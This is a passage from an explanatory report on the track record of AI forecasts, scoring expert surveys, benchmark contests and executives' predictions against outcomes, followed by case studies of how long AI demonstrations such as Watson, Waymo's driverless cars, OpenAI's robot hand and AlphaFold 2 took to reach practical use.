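These trends are hardest to check for the newest models. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, which runs to August 2026, 43 had an estimate of training compute, 26 had a METR time horizon, and only seven had both. All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Costa could draw a line through the seven points, but they cluster in time and can't be used to separate the effect of compute from the effects of better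 algorithms, data or testing. Kaplan's remark about overestimates raises further doubt about the compute estimates for closed models.

Some changes of trend also go unnoticed outside a lab for months. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The change may be smaller for text other than code, and the recent slope, fitted to less than a year of models, could shift as more appear. If the change holds, it is sharper than the one in 2024, and it came from pretraining, which many people had thought was running out of room for improvement. OpenAI's competitors and the public learned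 of it nine months after it began.

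## The record of forecasters

People outside AI laboratories mostly see announcements, because few see loss curves in time to use them. Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly asked them to predict what would come next. Respondents have included AI researchers, readers of AI newsletters, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events. Enough of the forecast dates have now passed to compare the answers with what happened.

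### Scoring the 2016 expert survey

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. It takes the difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the differences and averages them. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores

(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

and scores 0.64 if it doesn't happen. Lower is better, and anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

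In May and June 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 specific tasks. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the median answers in February 2023 and got a Brier score of 0.21. By its reading, the researchers had expected AI to be able to do about nine of the 32 tasks by then, and it could do ten.

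Three changes to the forecasts would each have made the score worse. It would have been 0.26 if every expert date had been 1.5 times further away and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, so the experts knew something about which tasks were easier as well as about the general pace.

The score depends on some debatable choices. Rethink Priorities rounded forecasts down, so a task given a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10% at the scoring date. It counted only public results, although the survey had asked what a well-funded laboratory could do within a year if it tried. It also changed its judgment on two milestones after readers objected, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Its 90% range for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. The experts' forecasts were slightly too fast if the true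 number was 7 and far too slow if it was 15.

The scoring date helped the experts too, because ChatGPT had come out three months earlier. A commenter on the post pointed out that some of the successes depended on ChatGPT, so the same forecasts would have had fewer successes in the autumn of 2022.

AI did text and coding tasks sooner than the experts expected, and games and robotics tasks later, a pattern the total doesn't show. The experts expected an even chance of AI beating the best StarCraft players within five years, playing *Angry Birds* better than any person within four, and folding laundry as well as people within five and a half. By Rethink Priorities' reading, AI had done none of these by 2023. The experts gave even odds of AI writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions within ten years, and it did both in under seven. Having just watched AlphaGo may well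 have contributed to these errors, but its effect is unknown because nobody had asked the experts the same questions before the match.

### Researchers' dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions, so the answers show how researchers' views changed as milestones arrived. The broadest question asks about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019.

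| Survey | Responses | Milestones since the previous survey | Even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | – | 2061 |
| September–October 2019 | 296 | AlphaZero, Transformer, BERT, GPT-2 | 2060 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | GPT-3, Gato | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 2047 |

The 2019 survey set an easier target, asking when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker. That should give an earlier date, so the unchanged date suggests that researchers had become no more optimistic. Among the 49 people whose answers Zhang and colleagues could match to their 2016 answers, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be chance.

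After BERT and GPT-2, researchers expected much faster progress in writing. In 2016 they had given AI an even chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2059, and in 2019 they gave it an even chance by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BERT and similar models may explain the change. However, researchers didn't treat this progress in writing as a step towards general capability.

The 2022 survey took place two years after GPT-3 and some months after InstructGPT. Fourteen months later, the forecast date was 13 years earlier, and the forecast for when machines could do every occupation had moved from 2164 to 2116. A larger sample doesn't seem to be the reason, because authors at the four conferences and journals added in 2023 gave similar answers to those at the original two.

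The survey can't separate the effect of ChatGPT, the obvious explanation for the change, from the effects of GPT-4, rival chatbots, or two open letters about the dangers of AI. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less, moving one year earlier on average, with 21 of 32 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, adds that forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks compared with 2016 had moved later since then. ChatGPT and the events around it seem to have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their estimate of what it would do in the next few years.

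The exact dates deserve little trust. In 2023, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% answered 17 years, while the answers of those asked to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34. The method of combining answers matters too, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains. Grace and colleagues get 2061 from the 2016 answers, and Zhang and colleagues get 2058. In a *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The 13-year shift is more reliable than either date, because the questions and method stayed the same and even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined answer for 2022.

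Nobody can score these dates yet, but some of the other 2022 answers were wrong almost at once. According to the commenter on Rethink Priorities' post, researchers put several milestones about five years away, and ChatGPT reached them within months.

### The forecast for mathematics

The largest error that can be scored concerns famous open problems in mathematics. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, and more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054, according to Todd. Between the two surveys, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the olympiad and OpenAI released o1. The four-year delay may only reflect different ways of averaging, but researchers clearly didn't bring the date forward much. AI began to solve such problems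 in September 2026.

After the olympiad gold medals of July 2025, experts still expected a long wait before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem or gave substantial help with one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which regularly surveys the same experts, reported a median forecast of 60% by 2040 and only 10% for 2027. The event happened, so the 2027 forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. The experts disagreed widely, and the most optimistic quarter gave at least an even chance by 2030. Todd, a panel member who was more bullish than most, gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

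Todd attributes part of the mistake to having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. A few people did better, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who predicted the surge in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Contests on benchmark scores

Benchmarks make better forecasting questions than human-level AI because a forecast can be checked against a score on a set date, with little room for argument. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks by the end of June 2022. On MATH, they expected the best score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but Minerva reached 50.3% in the last days of the contest, about the score they had expected for 2025. On the MMLU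 exam questions, they expected 57.1% and Chinchilla scored 67.5%. Their forecasts for two computer vision benchmarks were closer, within four percentage points of the results.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, began in June 2022 and ended that October, a month before ChatGPT. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely they had thought the scores that AI went on to achieve:

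| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Most of the tournament took place after Minerva's result, so a large surprise on MATH hadn't led either group to expect more such surprises. The four rows aren't independent evidence, though, because the same kind of model produced all four outcomes.

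Superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general distrust of new technology therefore doesn't explain their caution about AI.

Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or figures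 that change slowly, so the result doesn't prove that simple rules predict AI progress better than experts do.

### Forecasts for 2025

The best results for a group come from a survey that the AI Digest, a publication about AI, ran around the end of 2024. Epoch AI analysed it with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half expected human-level AI by 2030. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the organizers updated the starting scores several weeks after launching the survey.

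| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
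| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | – | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | – | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on OSWorld and Cybench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some who explained their low forecasts for Cybench thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. For SWE-bench Verified, some reasoned that scores usually rise quickly to saturation once they reach the middle of the range, which was sensible but did not hold that year.

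The survey also asked about the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

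Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the other respondents did, but they were no more accurate. Accuracy on next year's scores is therefore weak evidence of whose long-term forecast to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation between beliefs about existential risk and short-term accuracy.

### Forecasts for 2026

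Todd joined the expert panel in August 2025 and published a review of his forecasts, and other people's, in October 2026. Most of the benchmark forecasts had failed well before they were due:

- Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, the set of hard programming problems, he expected 23% by the end of 2026. Models reached 53% a year early.
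- Most of the panel expected the 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had said six hours, which looked on track.

On FrontierMath, Todd's forecast for 2026 was lower than the AI Digest group's forecast for 2025, even though Todd had seven more months of evidence. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's low score for the released o3, though accurate, made people doubt a real trend. Todd's own explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends.

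Todd also says he misread the scale. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top, so going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster can allow for this by extending the odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers, instead of the score. The best score on FrontierMath was about 2% in November 2024, or odds of 1 to 49. In August 2025 GPT-5 scored about 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, a 16-fold rise in nine months. Another 16 months at that pace would bring the score to about 98% at the end of 2026. Even a straight line through the two scores gives 66%, twice Todd's forecast.

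This calculation uses only two points and was chosen with the outcome already known. Corrections to the test in 2026 may also account for part of the later rise. The same method would have overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, where progress slowed in 2025. Still, the size of the gap suggests that forecasters would have made smaller errors if they had trusted the trend.

### Short forecasts, long forecasts and revenue

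Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over those 18 months. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Across all the contests, there is strong evidence that forecasts looking more than a year ahead are usually too low. The forecasts for MATH, MMLU, the olympiad and famous mathematics problems all looked at least two years ahead, and all were too low. The evidence that forecasts a year ahead are usually close is weaker.

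The evidence that short forecasts are reliable depends heavily on the AI Digest survey. Steinhardt's forecasters also looked about a year ahead, and they missed the MATH result by almost 38 points. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 within five months. Both misses came when a change in method abruptly improved models, and neither benchmark yet had a long trend to extend. The AI Digest forecasters had an advantage because they had just seen what o3, a reasoning model, could do on two of their five benchmarks. Their success suggests that a short forecast is reliable when the last big change in method is already public, and much less reliable when another is about to arrive.

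Revenue forecasts have been too low over every time horizon, even those by people who expected very fast progress. The AI Digest forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Many of them assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold, but even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Superforecasters on the expert panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion, however, may turn out to be too high.

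Demand is hard to forecast from capability because benchmarks may not show when a model becomes useful enough to pay for. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, and none had appeared. But the AI Digest group expected more public concern than there was.

### Forecasts that came too early

Overoptimistic forecasts are easier to find outside benchmark contests. Miles Brundage, whose doubts about AlphaGo had held up well, reviewed his own record in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) and got a Brier score of 0.22. He did best where he could extend a trend, as with Atari scores. He had given an 80% probability to a median Atari score between three and five times the human level, and the best system reached 4.34 times. However, that system used far more computation than its predecessors, and the best result with resources comparable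 to theirs was 2.23 times.

Brundage did worst where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on how fashionable a topic was. Soon after Microsoft claimed human parity on telephone calls, he gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" in 2017, and it wasn't. He also gave 70% each to superhuman play on *Montezuma's Revenge* and impressive results in transfer learning (using skills from one task on another). Neither happened that year.

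The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Predictions about what companies would build and sell did better than those about what investors and governments would do. The report's writers grade their own predictions and don't attach probabilities to them, so nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good for such specific predictions.

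Many of the failed predictions were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It counted this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training one model also failed within the year but came true later. A recent prediction that investment in humanoid robots would decline was wrong because it was too pessimistic.

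Company leaders and famous researchers have made bolder claims. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026, and only the one about olympiad gold by 2025 had come true. The four misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years;
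- Elon Musk's claim in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code in 2025;
- Sam Altman's expectation that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five cases can't show how reliable company leaders are in general. Todd's verdict, over the 18 months he examined, is more favorable. He found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. That allowance works for short forecasts, but tripling Hinton's five years would delay judgment until 2031, and a forecast whose deadline can always be extended can't be proved wrong.

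In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo and four co-authors offered a more careful version of the bullish view, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. They called 2027 the most likely year for general AI, though their median dates were later. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which would make it too optimistic but more accurate than almost any survey. Yet even this scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

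The forecasts about *Pokémon* and *Slay the Spire 2* were two of ten that Ajeya Cotra made for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The other eight covered four more areas, again pairing a task she gave an 80% chance with a harder one she gave 20%. By August, AI had solved the hardest olympiad problem, which she had given 80%, and had arguably produced a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal, which she had given 20%. It was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests, and even a child's birthday party was uncertain. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than forecast, but noted that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Contests and surveys have the same bias because they need questions that someone can settle. Forecasters may therefore look too cautious about AI as a whole when they were too cautious mainly about its most measurable skills.

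### Did people move too much or too little?

To measure how much an announcement changed opinion, researchers would need to survey the same people shortly before and after it. Nobody seems to have done this for AlphaGo, the Transformer, the scaling laws or InstructGPT. The existing surveys are a year or more apart, with many other events in between, and mostly have different respondents each time. The table gives the closest available comparisons.

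| Announcement | Evidence | Change in forecasts | Judged by later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | One survey soon after it | Unknown | Games and robots expected too soon, language too late |
| BERT and GPT-2, 2018–19 | Surveys in 2016 and 2019 | Bestselling novel 25 years sooner, human-level AI no sooner | Right about language, probably too little on general capability |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Surveys in 2019 and 2022 | None in the date for human-level AI | Too little |
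| ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–23 | Surveys in 2022 and 2023 | Human-level AI 13 years sooner | Too little on mathematics; unresolved on human-level AI |
| o3, December 2024 | One survey open at the time | Not measured | Forecasts for 2025 benchmarks about right |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Expert panel later that year | Not measured | Forecasts for mathematics far too low |

GPT-3 was a much clearer sign of general capability than ChatGPT, but researchers moved their forecasts earlier only after ChatGPT had made the progress famous. Those who moved their forecasts by 13 years in 2023 could have made much of that change in 2020, when GPT-3 came out.

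Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that each revision was too small. Forecasters who can predict that they will move a forecast earlier next year should move it earlier now. Since 2022, AI researchers, tournament forecasters and Todd have all revised their forecasts in the same direction. This evidence isn't conclusive, because one unexpected change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can cause several revisions.

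In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have also shifted towards earlier dates. Language models largely drafted the report, and people checked it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues treat the agreement between the three kinds of forecast as a sign that the shift is real, but add that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check its methods. The agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the people behind all three kinds of forecast saw the same announcements.

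Some experts revised their forecasts again after the mathematics results of autumn 2026. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. That forecast cannot be given a Brier score because it has no probability attached.

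## From demonstration to practical use

Companies have announced many milestones as steps towards a product, so a forecaster also needs to know how long people then waited for one. The waits here run from the first public demonstration to the time when customers, patients or professionals could use the result in ordinary life. Long waits have five main causes:

- The system meets rare cases that its developers did not prepare it for.
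- It fails too often in ordinary cases.
- Developers lack data for the real task.
- Regulators, hospitals or insurers want evidence that takes years to collect.
- The method behind the demonstration doesn't work on the new task, however long people wait.

### Watson

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which contestants lose money for wrong answers and so need to know when to stay silent. It beat two champions in a match recorded in January 2011, after almost four years of work, according to the project's leader, Ferrucci (2013). The team's target, in Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), *Building Watson*, was to attempt about 70% of the questions within three seconds and get more than 80% of those right. Watson answered a clue in five steps:

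1. It analysed the clue to work out what kind of thing the answer was, such as a country or a film.
2. It searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other text for possible answers. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates.
3. A quick filter reduced the candidates to about 100.
4. More than 50 scoring programs judged the evidence for each one. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A program that compared dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.
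5. A model trained on earlier questions combined the scores into a confidence level, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if that was high enough.

Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that the design was not specific to the quiz and that they had begun adapting it to medicine. In the week of the broadcast, IBM was naming medicine as Watson's next use, as Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported. But in December 2011 two of the system's builders wrote in *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) that moving Watson to a new field "requires inventing new technologies". They added that without plenty of data for training and testing, it would be very hard, if not impossible, to develop general algorithms there.

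IBM began selling Watson for Oncology about three years after the match. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software sorted possible treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. A 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the recommendations came entirely from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, who told the system which treatments they preferred for each kind of patient. Watson searched the medical literature only for supporting articles, and these did not always fit the patient. For example, a South Korean surgeon found that it recommended a drug for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes but cited a study of patients whose cancer had reached them.

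Watson failed in cancer care mainly because the method IBM had used for the quiz did not carry over. Past quiz clues have known answers, so IBM's engineers could measure every change to Watson and keep the ones that helped. Cancer care often has no agreed right answer, and the hospital's doctors trained Watson on their own preferences rather than on which patients survived. The doctors took nearly six years to cover seven types of cancer, and during that time the guidelines for one kind of lung cancer changed within a week.

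Data was the other problem. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than three years and $60 million on its own Watson adviser before shelving it. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that teaching the machine to read doctors' notes, with their abbreviations and errors, was much harder than expected. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient respond to which treatment.

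Regulation did not cause the failure, because neither the United States nor South Korea required a clinical trial before hospitals bought the system, and IBM did not run one. Most of the published studies measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own specialists. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, counts 26 such evaluations, with agreement ranging from 23% to 96%. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies and defined agreement generously, counting a match if the doctors' choice was among either the recommended treatments or those worth considering. Even high agreement would not have shown that Watson improved care, because a system that always agrees with the specialists gives them no new information. Watson was probably most useful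 where there were no specialists, such as at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer doctors and followed its advice almost every time.

By 2018 more than a dozen IBM partners had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to the trade publication MM+M. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The sale did not include the core Watson technology (Ridley 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). Martin Kohn, a doctor at IBM, had suggested starting with a narrower job, such as predicting bad reactions to a particular drug, but said he was told he didn't understand (Lohr 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*).

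### Driverless cars

On 20 October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a small Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. The car's top speed was 25 miles per hour (Waymo, 2020). Google had taken him for a ride in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort, and in 2014 in a closed car park, according to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016). Google announced the 2015 ride only in December 2016, when it turned the project into a separate business called Waymo.

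One of the engineers, Nathaniel Fairfield, was cautious about what the ride meant. "We've had almost driverless technology for a decade," he said in EEDesignIt's *Google's driverless car transports blind man*, adding that the hard parts of driving take the time. Executives made bolder forecasts:

- Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years.
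- Ford said in 2016 that by 2021 it would build cars without steering wheels for a ride-hailing service. It gave up the plan in 2022.
- Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with a company employee in each car.

In November 2017 Waymo (2017) announced that its fully self-driving vehicles "are here". Korosec (2017), *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, reported that about 100 Waymo minivans were then driving around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, without a test driver. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, five years after Mahan's ride and three years later than Brin had forecast.

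Growth after that was fast, then slowed. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* calculated that at this rate they would reach a million by early 2026. In November 2026 they were a little over half a million, so the latest doubling took about a year and a half.

However, expansion to new cities has sped up. Waymo opened its Houston service to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone that August. In Phoenix, the service opened to everyone three years after the first cars ran without test drivers.

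#### Why one good ride is weak evidence

A car that makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles on average has a 99% chance of completing a ten-mile demonstration without one. A fleet of these cars giving half a million rides a week, averaging five miles each, would make about 2,500 serious mistakes a week. One successful demonstration isn't enough to tell this car from one that is a thousand times safer, and most of the work between 2015 and 2020 went into making that improvement in safety.

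Regulation explains little of the wait before 2020, because Waymo was already allowed to run driverless cars in Arizona in 2017. It mattered more in 2026, after the cars failed in unusual situations. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025 and paused them nationwide the following May, after cars drove into construction zones. It began bringing them back in late July. On 5 November 2026 three cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

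Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that nobody was hurt in these incidents and that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. But the failures recurred after Waymo tried to correct them. It then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because of how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. People handle both situations easily, but each roadworks site is laid out differently, so engineers can't prepare a car for every one.

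#### The safety figures

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, a difference of 841 crashes. That works out to about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

The comparison uses human crash rates on city streets, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways. The cars travel only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) pointed out. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, too few for a firm conclusion about fatal crashes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles,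 so its older safety record may not apply to the current cars. He also objects to calling them autonomous, because remote staff help when the cars have trouble.

Despite these limits, the reduction in injury crashes is too large to be due to small changes in method. Forecasters in the mid-2010s correctly predicted that driverless cars would work, but they expected them far too early.

### The robot hand

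OpenAI's robot hand is an example of a different kind of delay, in which a laboratory abandoned its own method and others reached the goal another way. The hand learned to turn a block to a requested position in July 2018 and handled a Rubik's cube in October 2019. OpenAI trained the controlling network in simulation because a real hand would have worn out long before it had practised enough. Training for the cube took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The simulator kept changing details such as the cube's size, weight and friction, and a network that could cope with all these variations could also control the real hand.

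The robot hand was less capable than the headlines suggested. A conventional program worked out which faces of the Rubik's Cube to turn, and the network only carried out the moves. The hand succeeded in 20% of attempts when the cube was scrambled as thoroughly as possible, and in 60% with an easier scramble.

OpenAI closed its robotics programme in October 2020, according to *Bye Bye Bots*, but the public learned of it only in July 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the work, said on a podcast that the team had hoped to "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning", but that some components were missing (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). He also said that a shortage of data had held robotics back, while other fields had plenty, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI moved the effort to those fields, including language.

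Robot developers later made up for some of the missing data by starting with models trained on text and images. In October 2024 the company Physical Intelligence released π0, which adds a movement controller to such a model. The company trained it further on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, and it could fold laundry straight from a dryer. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models of 2025 use the same approach. The general model can already recognize a shirt or a mug and interpret "put it on the shelf", so the robot recordings mainly have to teach movement, whereas OpenAI's hand had to learn everything from practice with one object.

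In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That was a proof of concept, and reliability is still a problem. A robot that moves 100 parts an hour and fails with 4% of them would need help four times an hour.

Engineers still use OpenAI's approach to train many robots to walk, in simulations with randomly varied conditions. But useful robot hands were at least seven years away when OpenAI demonstrated the cube, and the hands that came closest in 2026 drew more on language models than on that work.

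### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 went from demonstration to wide use in eight months. Proteins are chains of smaller units that fold into complicated shapes, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded shape, because a change in one has to be matched by a change in the other. The network combines many such clues to predict the protein's three-dimensional structure.

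In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. The organizers regarded scores above about 90 as roughly as accurate as experimental results. DeepMind released the code in July 2021, along with predictions for nearly all human proteins, and a year later it published more than 200 million predicted structures. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction.

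Protein structure prediction avoided the usual causes of delay. The contest set the same task that scientists needed done, using proteins whose structures had not been published. A public archive of about 170,000 structures provided enough training data. Each prediction comes with an estimate of its own accuracy, so scientists can ignore the doubtful parts or check them in the laboratory. They also don't need a regulator's approval to use a prediction. Uses further from the contest, such as drug development, have been slower. A structure helps chemists design a drug, but testing the drug in patients still takes years.

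AlphaFold 2 had little to do with the rise in general AI capability. It used the Transformer's attention mechanism, but the language models that became general systems needed nothing from AlphaFold 2. It is among the most important results of its decade but one of the less useful for forecasting AI as a whole. The scaling laws published ten months earlier had no direct use for the public but were a good guide to later progress in AI. Histories of AI tend to confuse a milestone's importance with its predictive value.

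### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists is one of the best-known failed forecasts in AI. By 2017 researchers had announced neural networks that matched specialists at spotting particular diseases in images, but the number of radiologists has kept growing. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's remark and was using hundreds of AI tools. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* the same year that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology.

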